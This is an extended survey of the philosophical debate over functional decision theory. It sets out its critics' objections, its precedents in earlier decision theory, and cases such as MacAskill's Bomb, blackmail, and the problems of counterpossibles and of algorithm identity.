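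He still thought a journal could probably have published the paper after a few more rounds of major revisions. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he denies that this one rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. He mainly blames the paper's lack of clarity and accuracy. The rejection is thus only weak evidence that FDT is false. It's better evidence about the authors' scholarship, and a newcomer shouldn't rely on this paper to learn what defenders of CDT and EDT think.

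### What other philosophers had already proposed

Schwarz also complained that FDT closely resembles earlier theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, which the paper didn't mention. In the public version, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1994 article by Gauthier, but not *Morals by Agreement*, the 1986 book that Schwarz had in mind. They don't cite Fisher or explain how FDT differs from any of these theories.

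Gauthier proposed judging dispositions before acts. He held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is rational even when the act itself leaves her worse off. In Parfit's hitchhiker case, someone disposed to pay the driver gets out of the desert, so on this view she should pay. *desirable dispositions and rational actions*, a LessWrong post, equates Gauthier's position with the one contributors to the site had been defending. Parfit replied to Gauthier that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition to act irrationally. Critics now make the same reply to FDT.

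Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's theory. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, he argues that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his version or CDT. He prefers his own because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. Yudkowsky knew about this theory. When a LessWrong reader asked what timeless decision theory did that Fisher's didn't, another pointed out that Yudkowsky had already answered in detail. One objection on the site was that Fisher starts counting a disposition's benefits too late, so he can miss the effect of an earlier prediction. The FDT paper could have explained this in a paragraph.

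The theories also differ in whom the supposed change affects. Under a disposition theory, you consider what would happen if *you* were disposed to choose differently. Under FDT, the change also extends to everyone else who uses the same decision procedure, including strangers who died long ago.

Edward McClennen approached the same problem through plans. People who reconsider at every step can end up with a sure loss they would have avoided by sticking to a plan. In a 1990 book, McClennen argued that being able to stick to a plan is part of being rational. This helps the hitchhiker, who can form her plan in the desert. It's less clear that it helps someone who meets Newcomb's predictor without warning and so has no plan to stick to.

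Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) considers a "cohesive" decision theory, under which people act as they would have bound themselves to act from the start, even if they never actually made a plan. Some philosophers had argued that leading people to disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only when they can't bind themselves in advance. Meacham suggests rejecting that defence. The cohesive theory is very close to the updateless theory that Wei Dai posted in 2009, so LessWrong and academic philosophy arrived at much the same idea at about the same time. Meacham discusses versions based on CDT and on EDT, but gives no special role to computations or their outputs.

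Wolfgang Spohn argued in a 2012 article that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Spohn thinks we should all turn ourselves into one-boxers in advance, in case we ever face the problem. Spohn's view gives the same answer as FDT without asking anyone to imagine that a mathematical function has a different output. Schwarz groups Fisher's theory, Meacham's and FDT together as theories on which people should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose.

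Other philosophers had anticipated much of FDT's advice, as well as the idea of judging a decision theory by how well its followers do. Yudkowsky and Soares added subjunctive dependence, which lets one rule cover copies, predictors and groups of like-minded voters. They admit they haven't worked out this part of the theory.

### "Cheating Death in Damascus" and later discussion

A related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, did better with the journals. Soares wrote it with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic decision theorist then affiliated with Rutgers and the University of Illinois, and they presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle (Soares and Levinstein 2017). The paper offers new counterexamples to CDT and EDT. In one, the best act is "causally dominated", meaning that by CDT's standards another act is at least as good whatever the facts are, and sometimes better. MIRI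 announced in *New paper* (2017) that FDT gained more utility than all earlier theories in every case Soares and Levinstein considered.

The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the field, published "Cheating Death in Damascus" in May 2020. Levinstein and Soares had toned it down a little since 2017, when they wrote in the abstract that CDT and EDT "face fatal counterexamples". The published version (Levinstein and Soares 2020) leaves out "fatal". They also acknowledged that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles if it is to succeed. The paper's publication supports Schwarz's view that FDT was a suitable subject for a journal, but it is little evidence about Yudkowsky's scholarship, because he wasn't an author.

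Some philosophers have mentioned FDT favourably. Preston Greene, who argues that we should test decision theories by their success, described it in a 2018 book chapter as an improved version of Meacham's cohesive theory. But the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves told an interviewer that nobody had written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory as rigorously as CDT and EDT. She couldn't tell whether they were real competitors or intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

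Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. They note that cohesive and functional decision theory (FDT) agree with EDT about that problem. The paper treats FDT as a known position that a journal's readers should keep in mind, which is some recognition but not support.

Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, examines FDT more closely in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He says that he favours CDT and disagrees with the case against CDT, but he argues that FDT's difficulty with impossible suppositions can be solved. He also answers one of Schwarz's technical objections to FDT.

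### How many academics accept it?

In June 2026, Adelstein claimed in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. He had first allowed for one, Levinstein, but changed the number to "literally zero" after learning that Levinstein doesn't accept it. The correction matters because "Cheating Death in Damascus" is the obvious evidence of academic support for FDT, and Levinstein is one of its two authors.

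Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered that he was "just barely" a published academic decision theorist and that Adelstein could count him. But he agreed with the critics that FDT, as originally stated, relies on counterpossibles and on an undefined idea of when two algorithms are the same. He defended a "pragmatic" version that avoids both and falls back on CDT when it finds no useful connection between the agent's decision and the rest of the world. Whether he brings the number of academic decision theorists who support FDT to one depends on whether this repaired version counts as FDT.

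Another reply was that Adelstein had defined experts too narrowly. A LessWrong commenter said that the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work at AI companies and other organisations outside universities, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. A university post doesn't make someone an expert, but the commenter named no one and gave no figures, so the comment doesn't establish how much support FDT has.

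Academics who take one box in Newcomb's problem add little to the count of FDT's academic supporters. *The philosopher's paradox* (2019) lists Michael Dummett, Terence Horgan, Huw Price and Spohn among the one-boxers, but several of them wrote decades before FDT existed.

Adelstein's claim that FDT has almost no academic support therefore seems roughly right, although he didn't survey anyone. He goes further and suggests that nearly all the relevant experts have rejected FDT after considering it at length. The two critiques he recommends, by Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill, are both online posts. They are detailed and well informed, but they don't show how many other decision theorists have studied the theory and rejected it, and some may never have read the paper.

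### Are the two sides asking different questions?

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, had read Schwarz and MacAskill, felt that he understood them, and wasn't persuaded. He guessed that academic decision theorists were unenthusiastic because they don't much care about the question that interested him, which is how to write down a decision theory that would have good results if he built an intelligent agent to use it. He also thought that Schwarz's complaints about the neglect of Gauthier and Fisher were probably "completely legitimate".

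Shlegeris drew on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the disagreement was mostly about what decision theory is for. Christiano said most causal decision theorists would agree that if they had the power to stop taking the "right" actions, they should. He considered updateless theories clearly more suitable than CDT or EDT for building AI, but didn't think the two groups disagreed about what is true.

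Philosophers call this the distinction between a *criterion of rightness*, which specifies what makes a choice rational, and a *decision procedure*, which is a method that someone follows in choosing. A causal theorist can hold that taking both boxes is the rational choice and still build a machine that takes one, for the same reason that she would bind herself in advance. In the same discussion, a participant who leaned towards CDT said that he didn't want AI systems that always follow CDT, and that he knew a few others who felt the same.

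This probably explains some of the indifference, but it doesn't answer the paper's critics. Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to answer the philosophers' question. They present FDT as a "normative theory of decision-making" and suggest that it may be the correct theory of rational choice. They compare it directly with CDT and EDT, and they explicitly refuse to call a procedure rational if it recommends that its users abandon it. As Adelstein says, someone who only wants to know how to program an AI shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than the ones philosophers endorse.

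Some defenders of FDT don't accept the explanation either. One argued that the question of what makes a decision good is the same for an AI as for a brain, much as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He placed FDT in the tradition of Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham and Greene, who all tie rationality closely to success. He conceded that the paper explains poorly where it fits, and blamed this on Yudkowsky and Soares's limited knowledge of the philosophical literature. On this account, academics were already debating the question, and the two failed to show that they had something to add.

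The two groups also don't fully agree about what to build. Shlegeris noted that a CDT agent choosing a theory for its successor wouldn't choose the updateless one, because it would see no benefit in a successor that tried to please predictors who had already made up their minds. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But if he wanted to design a successful agent, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would cooperate with its twin because it didn't want the twin to go to prison, and if it also had some pride, it would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

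## The Bomb and blackmail cases

Schwarz calls some of FDT's advice "insane", and his simplest example is blackmail. In it, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a one-time payment of $1. He thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who refuse. Schwarz can't see how that matters to someone who is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

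He adds two conditions to rule out the easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could end up in this position. You are also certain that nothing like it will ever happen to you again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation.

Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on how often the blackmailer gets it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once it is running she can't stop it, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose that 0.09% of the time she wrongly expects payment. Someone who would pay always gets the threat and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse gets it 0.09% of the time and loses $1,000,000 when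 it comes, which averages out at $900. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a person holding the letter. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and FDT recommends paying. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because that would make refusing even cheaper.)

So FDT recommends refusing when the error rate is below the demand divided by the damage. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT withholds the $1 only from a blackmailer who makes this mistake less than once in a million times. A commenter on Schwarz's post thought he had overlooked this. Schwarz replied that his objection needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is fallible and FDT still recommends refusing, and there clearly are such cases. The arithmetic makes the advice look less reckless, but it doesn't remove the objection.

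### Procreation

Schwarz's other, stranger example is a man deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance the man would never have been born, and he would much rather live miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children.

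Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 90 and never existing 0, and that there is a 50% chance his father's choice depended on the same output of FDT. Having children then scores 90, while not having them scores 50 because half the weight goes to his never existing.

People who refuse blackmail benefit from their policy because fewer blackmailers target them, but the son gets no such benefit. His father decided decades ago, without predicting anything about him, and would have made the same choice whatever the son was like. The two choices are linked only because both men use FDT. Schwarz says he can't find even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here, while a follower of CDT in the same position would stay childless and happy.

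Some of Schwarz's readers called the story impossible. They argued that the father had the son's reason for having children only if his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and stayed childless. Schwarz answered that the son need only believe that his father probably faced the same choice. Another reader complained that the comparison is lopsided, because a son who follows CDT is choosing between a good life and a bad one, while a son who follows FDT is choosing between a bad life and none. This reply counts the misfortune of people who never existed against CDT. If every father had used his own son's theory, few followers of CDT would have been born, but a man deciding what to do has already been born.

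### MacAskill's Bomb

The case people now argue about most comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a note the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill posted on LessWrong. He apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper and said he was "not much of a decision theorist".

You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing in it if she predicted you would take Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody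 will ever predict your choices again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. They differ because the theories evaluate the choice from different points in time.

| | Before the prediction | After seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, otherwise free | Burn to death |
| Take Right | Pay $100 | Pay $100 |

Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left saves $100 and carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of a horrible death. If the death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, the policy's expected cost is *D* ÷ 10²⁴, which exceeds $100 only if *D* exceeds $10²⁶. If *D* is $10 billion, the expected cost is a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. Once the agent has seen the bomb, though, taking Left costs *D* for certain, so Right is better for anyone who would pay $100 to stay alive.

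MacAskill thinks the agent should go by the second calculation. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of every option's payoff should choose the option with the highest one. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy this principle, and FDT doesn't. A reader might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they see, but MacAskill replies that a principle about near-certainty would support the same argument.

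Some of the case's force may come from how it is told. One LessWrong reader compared it to a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the person who presses it. Most people wouldn't press the button, although they take far bigger risks for less whenever they cross a road. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, which removes the horror but keeps the conflict. If the predictor errs less than 10% of the time, FDT recommends accepting a $1,000 fine that the agent can see and could avoid by paying $100.

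### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person sees in the Left box.

Suppose the simulation sees an empty box. It takes Left, because Left is free and harmless, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. If you find a bomb there anyway, the predictor has made an error of the kind she makes once in a trillion trillion predictions. Her prediction didn't depend on how you react to a visible bomb, so a policy of avoiding visible bombs doesn't make a bomb more likely. Even Dai's updateless theory therefore recommends Right, and there is no disagreement.

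If the simulation sees a bomb, as you do, then the predictor has predicted how you react to a visible bomb. A person who would take Left anyway will almost certainly never see a bomb, while one who would take Right will almost certainly see one and pay, so FDT does recommend Left in this version.

Stuart Armstrong similarly complained that the predictor both forecasts your choice and tells you the forecast. Some people arguing about Bomb are probably just imagining different set-ups. But the ambiguity is easily removed by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb, and later versions of the case do this. FDT's defenders need an answer to those versions.

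### Judging a case by how it came about

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the fullest reply. He holds that any decision problem should come with a way of predictably putting people into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". The construction determines how likely each outcome was at the start, and he would judge a choice by those probabilities. By those probabilities, someone who takes Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than someone who takes Right. He compares complaining about the bomb to making an excellent bet, losing, and deciding that the bet was foolish. Another MIRI employee compared it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that then crashed.

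MacAskill had seen this idea in a comment on his draft and thought it gave silly results. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tried both and prefer hummus. He argued that, going by your original probabilities, you should order avocado. Demski correctly answered that we should judge policies, and that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even by the original probabilities. In ordinary life, following the best policy and responding to the evidence lead to the same choices. They differ only when something in the world has already reacted to the policy, as the predictor has in Bomb.

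The gambling comparison works less well. The gambler chose before the dice fell and gets no second choice. If somebody offered to cancel his losing bet for $100, it would be foolish to refuse on the grounds that the odds had once been good. The person looking at the bomb is getting that kind of offer. Demski has shown that FDT is best by a definite standard, but a critic can still ask why anyone should keep using that standard after learning how things turned out. The MIRI employee who made the comparison with the plane admitted that this step needs a justification, and that the case for it hadn't been as compelling as he would like.

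He had a better argument against Guaranteed Payoffs itself. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1, but she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. Once you lose, you are certain of the payoffs, and paying costs you $1, so the principle requires you to back out. People who follow it never win anything, while people who pay make 50 cents a bet on average. Another commenter mentioned innocent people who refuse to answer police questions so that a refusal won't be a sign of guilt. Several pointed out that the principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case.

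MacAskill can accept all of these results, but the examples show that his principle isn't neutral, because anyone who thinks paying the driver is rational has already rejected the principle.

Adelstein offers a case with the same structure as the hitchhiker. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those he predicts will, thirty years later, painfully cut off one of their own legs for no benefit. You woke up thirty years ago. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, provided that losing it is less than about 99.9% as bad as never having woken. Adelstein thinks this is crazy, because the chance that you are awake is already 100%. But his example is a weaker objection to FDT than Bomb, where the policy only ever saves $100. Here, about 999 in 1,000 people who would cut off the leg get thirty years of life with both legs and more life after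 that, while about 999 in 1,000 who wouldn't never wake up.

### The claim that you may be the copy

Another defence is that the person looking at the bomb can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left burns nobody and keeps the bomb out of the real box.

If you see a bomb, the odds that you are the simulation depend on which box you would take. If you would take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real you sees one only when the predictor errs, so you are almost certainly the simulation. If you would take Right, the simulation and the real you both almost always see one, so the odds are about even.

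Adelstein gives two answers. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she is the real one. The second is that decision theorists usually assume the chooser is self-interested, so a simulation would care about itself and not about a stranger who resembles it. Schwarz had already answered a version of this defence for the blackmail case, which held that your decision whether to pay settles whether you are real or merely hypothetical. He replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

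Defenders can resist the stipulation by saying that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person must itself be conscious. They have more trouble with the objection from self-interest. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, reasoned that if he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference to him, because the simulation ends as soon as he chooses, whereas if he is real, Left kills him. Someone who cares about himself but not his copies should therefore take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent such selfishness because it scores whole histories of the world without marking any one person as "me", so anyone who follows it has to care about their copies. Dai concluded that a version of the Bomb argument "actually works" against applying his theory to humans, though he saw no reason to give an AI such selfish values.

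Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself, before opening her eyes, to take Left. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had not in fact bound herself, and he wasn't sure what to say to that.

The defence also depends on the predictor having used a copy of you, a detail that critics can change. If the predictor had used a long questionnaire instead, there would be no copy that you might be. A defender of FDT would still have to recommend Left if they thought the predictor's forecast depended closely enough on how you decide.

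### Commitment instead of rationality

In July 2026 a LessWrong post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, tried to settle the dispute by treating FDT and its relatives as a study of which commitments are worth having, and leaving the question of what is rational to decision theory. Both sides accept that people would often do well to bind themselves in advance, for example to refuse blackmail. The post suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer. In Bomb she takes Left and burns, out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that the act is irrational.

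The commitment reading makes FDT's advice easier to understand, because people do keep promises to themselves after the reason for them has gone. Accepting this reading also means granting most of the critics' case. Schwarz, MacAskill and Adelstein objected that refusing blackmail is not the rational act once the blackmail has come, though they never denied that being the sort of person who refuses can benefit you. The commitment reading is consistent with both points.

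Wei Dai objected for that reason. He thought that winning the argument over what "rational" means mattered more than making the advice palatable. He didn't want to concede, until someone had ruled out a more elegant theory on which people should do what is rational at all times, that they should force their future selves to be irrational. The post's author replied that he meant the reframing mainly as a way to start conversations and didn't think it ultimately worked. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series to which the post belongs, argues that the full theory makes no sense without certain metaphysical commitments, which it goes on to defend.

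Bomb also shows a limit of the idea, because the predictor is long dead. If she made her forecast before you had heard of the general commitment, then making the commitment now can't cause her to have left the box empty, and a follower of CDT has no reason to extend it to her. People may also be unable to bind themselves so firmly. Dai doubted that they could without some future technology for altering minds.

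### Does FDT get more utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for FDT on the claim that its followers get more utility. MacAskill agrees with the spirit of that test but finds that their paper uses it in several senses. Sometimes they mean the utility a follower of FDT gets over her life. Elsewhere they mean the average from facing one dilemma repeatedly, the expected amount at some unspecified moment, or the amount in "fair" problems only. At one point they count what happens in worlds other than the agent's actual one.

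Another of the paper's examples shows how much the choice of measure matters. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites.

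Among people who get a letter, those who pay have each lost $1,000 and those who refuse have each lost $1,000,000. But if half of all houses have termites, people who would pay if they got a letter lose $500,500 on average, and people who would refuse lose $500,000. Comparing how much money people have once they are in a situation therefore favours a payment that achieves nothing. Defenders of CDT avoid this by comparing people whose houses are in the same state, but a follower of EDT or FDT needn't accept that method.

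MacAskill and Adelstein both complain that each theory comes out best by the measure it recommends. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the problems came about. Selfish followers of CDT generally do best by that measure, but he admits he can't prove it is the right measure.

Schwarz has not found CDT entirely comfortable either. In 2022 a reader's puzzle about autopilots led him to imagine three pilots who fly a plane by majority vote, all using the same data. A cosmic ray may, with tiny probability, have disturbed one of them, in which case the plane should divert. Under CDT, each pilot reasons that her vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would mean that something had gone wrong, so she votes to divert. All three reason this way, so they divert a flight that has nothing wrong with it. Schwarz called the result perplexing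 at first glance and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

### Punishing environments and "fair" problems

Critics have also invented worlds in which FDT's followers do badly. Schwarz imagines someone who gives followers of FDT only bad options and followers of CDT great ones. Adelstein suggests a government that tortures anyone who believes FDT, or a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A defender of FDT, replying on LessWrong to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, called this a bad argument because for any theory, one can imagine a world that rewards everyone except its followers.

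That reply is correct, and it is why Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only in fair problems. The torturing government reacts to people's beliefs, and Adelstein's generous predictor reacts to what people would do in a different dilemma, so neither problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The critics' examples do show that "FDT gets more utility" is false without that restriction.

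A story in the comments on Schwarz's post shows how awkward the restriction can be. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him, she had worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday. It recommended giving the money back, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. FDT compares keeping $11 with having been paid only $10, so it recommends handing over the $9. A follower of CDT keeps all $20. The commenter who devised the story considered it fair by any normal definition, because Alice neither knows nor cares which theory Fred uses. It probably isn't fair by the paper's wording, because her mood depended on FDT's advice and not on Fred's behaviour. If so, "unfair" problems include some in which nobody is trying to punish FDT's followers, and a sceptic may suspect that the label just marks the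 cases where they lose.

Demski conceded that the paper "dropped the ball" here. He would have used a simple setting from game theory, the single-player game, which consists of chance events and one player's moves. Nobody can describe an unfair problem in that setting, and the best policy is well defined as the one with the highest expected value at the start of the game. The updateless theory recommends that policy. He also denied that the three theories are on a par, saying that only FDT recommends its own use.

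This is much clearer than anything in the paper, and it makes the claim about utility true by construction. A defender of CDT can agree that the policy is the best one to have at the start of the game but deny that this settles what to do partway through.

### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill's own proposal, which he calls global CDT, builds on that denial. It applies expected utility, as CDT understands it, to anything we might want to assess, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the right act is to defect. (He assumes that the other player would use the money poorly.) But it may still be right for someone to be the sort of person who cooperates, if she will play many times or if others can tell what she is like. On his view, cooperating is then an irrational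 act that comes from a disposition it was rational to have, so no one thing is both rational and irrational.

Global CDT handles blackmail well. It's good to be someone who refuses to pay, but if the threat arrives anyway, paying is rational. In Bomb, if a person could have shaped her character before the predictor examined her, she would have made herself someone who takes Left. Once she is standing in front of the bomb, she should take Right if she still can.

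Demski thought this conceded more than MacAskill realised. MacAskill's method also lets us assess the output of a person's way of deciding when she sees the bomb, and the best output is "Left", which agrees with FDT. MacAskill can accept this and still say that the right act is to take Right. But under global CDT, the person can't both have the best disposition and perform the best act. Global CDT also gives no weight to predictions already made, so it doesn't reproduce all of FDT's advice.

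The dispute is about whether rationality belongs to acts or to policies. If it belongs to acts, only the consequences of each option from that point on matter, and a rational person pays the $1, takes Right and, once she is in the city, keeps the driver's $1,000. On the policy view, she does the reverse in all three cases. Yudkowsky and Soares try to get from the act view to the policy view by arguing that it is rational to do whatever it is rational to commit to. Their critics reject that step, while Guaranteed Payoffs assumes the act view. Many people will want to pay the driver and also to take Right. Unless they think burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, none of CDT, EDT and FDT recommends both.

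## Whether functional decision theory gives definite answers

The argument about Bomb assumes that FDT recommends taking Left. Some critics doubt that it recommends anything, because Yudkowsky and Soares never explained how to follow its central instruction. MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note", and Adelstein calls it "devoid of genuine content". If these critics are right, the advice about Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's sense of what the answers should be, not from the theory.

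In functional decision theory, you suppose that your decision procedure, a mathematical function, returns a particular answer. If it actually returns "one box", then "it returns two boxes" is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is false.

### Reasoning from a false sum

In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. For example, 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so if it were also 7337, then 7336 would equal 7337. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so a box with $0 in it would contain $1,000,000. Schwarz points out that mathematicians accept such consequences in proofs by contradiction. They suppose that there is a largest prime, accept whatever follows, and stop when they reach an absurdity. If FDT's suppositions work like that, then had FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would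 also have contained a million dollars and, Schwarz adds, a round square.

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the way mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures. But a mathematician who supposes such a conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is true, and asks what to expect if it turns out to be false. The agent in their Newcomb example, by contrast, is almost sure that her procedure returns "one box", and asks what would have happened if it hadn't.

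Their comparison with Fermat's last theorem is better. In the 1980s mathematicians proved that any counterexample to the theorem would yield an elliptic curve with a very odd property, and in the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved the theorem by showing that no such curve exists. People can evidently draw useful conclusions from an impossible supposition if they stop in time, but FDT needs a rule for when to stop.

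Even if the agent stops in time, her probabilities may not be coherent. Someone with coherent probabilities who is certain of some axioms is also certain of everything they imply. Schwarz thinks the agent should stay certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that her function returns "two boxes". But basic arithmetic implies that it doesn't, so she has to be certain of both a claim and its denial. Expected utility is an average weighted by probabilities, so she then can't calculate it reliably.

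Kocurek answers that someone who supposes an impossibility is temporarily giving her words other meanings, much as we do when we ask how many legs a horse would have if tails were legs. With the meanings changed, "my function returns two boxes" can be true without contradiction, and ordinary probabilities can describe her beliefs. This resolves the incoherence but leaves open which new meanings she should consider. Kocurek admits that the range is vast and that he has no complete theory.

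Demski relies instead on logical induction, a method developed at MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. He thinks this largely answers the complaint about probabilities, but says researchers have so far derived only something close to EDT from it. The method gives expectations conditional on learning that a function returned some answer, which matches FDT in some problems but not in general.

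It is also unclear how much else should change along with the output. Suppose FDT recommends refusing in one problem and paying in another. When the agent supposes that FDT recommends paying in the first, does FDT's advice in the second stay the same? If not, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in another kind of situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes want FDT to treat the answers to different decisions as linked. They describe a woman who would gain the equivalent of $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but who gains $1,000 each time she skips one. Under FDT, she should go. If there are no relevant differences between this week's decision and next week's, she should assume that she will decide the same way both times. But next week she will have different memories, so strictly speaking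 the function will have a different input. The formula doesn't specify which differences are relevant, so whoever draws the graph has to decide.

MacAskill tried to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 and arrived at one without atoms, since physics depends on mathematics. Adelstein raises the problem of near-copies, asking whether his brother's function would have returned a different answer if his own had. A predictor's model of a person is rarely exact, so he concludes that FDT has no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs a perfect simulation. The objection has much less force against Andy's case, where one function produces both choices, but few real predictors work that way.

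### Supposing that you were a different sort of agent

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition when agents could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is possible. Kocurek develops the idea by suggesting that "my decision procedure" can work like "the mayor", a phrase that would have picked out someone else if the election had gone differently. Most people don't know which function describes their decisions, so they can suppose that their procedure, whatever it is, returns "one box" without supposing any false mathematics. Kocurek argues that this reading still gives FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the lesion case and Death in Damascus. The supposition is impossible only for agents who are certain which procedure they use and hold that fixed, such as an AI that can read its own code.

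Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal and rejected it. An agent could ask what would happen if she used a different function. But the predictor modelled the function she actually has, so she would also have to suppose that the predictor's model changed, and they think this brings back the original difficulty.

They seem to have given up too soon in the case of ordinary predictors. If you had been a different sort of person last week, a predictor who studied you then would have studied that sort of person, through ordinary cause and effect. Their reply works better for a twin on the far side of the universe, who would have been the same however you had turned out. Kocurek's reading therefore preserves much of FDT's advice, but that part is close to what Gauthier and Fisher had already proposed.

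### Two calculators and a minus sign

FDT also needs a way to determine when two physical things run the same algorithm, and MacAskill argues that nothing settles this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that the minus signs are swapped, so it displays −4 for 2 + 2 and leaves negative answers unsigned. If people there read the sign as we do, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm from ours. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, the algorithm is the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical objects and various ways of interpreting them. The same would be true of you and a simulation of you, so whether FDT recommends taking one box or two would depend on the interpretation.

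David Chalmers has one of the best-known accounts of what makes a physical system carry out a computation. He was answering Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had argued that a rock or a wall can be described as running almost any program if one is free enough in labelling its states. Chalmers requires the parts of the system to correspond to the parts of the computation and to affect each other as the computation prescribes. The parts must also be ones that would have changed in the right way if the input had been different. A wall doesn't have that structure, however its states are labelled.

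This resolves much of the calculator example, because both machines have circuits that add, whatever people take the minus sign to mean. But Chalmers accepts that one object carries out many computations at once. His account gives a real test of whether you and a simulation share a particular computation, but it doesn't determine which computation is your decision procedure. If the procedure includes every neuron, only a near-perfect simulation shares it, but if only the final choice matters, anything that reliably matches you might share it. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the prediction of a shrewd judge of character to count, and she may predict you without sharing your causal structure at all, so FDT needs a different kind of sameness from the one Chalmers describes.

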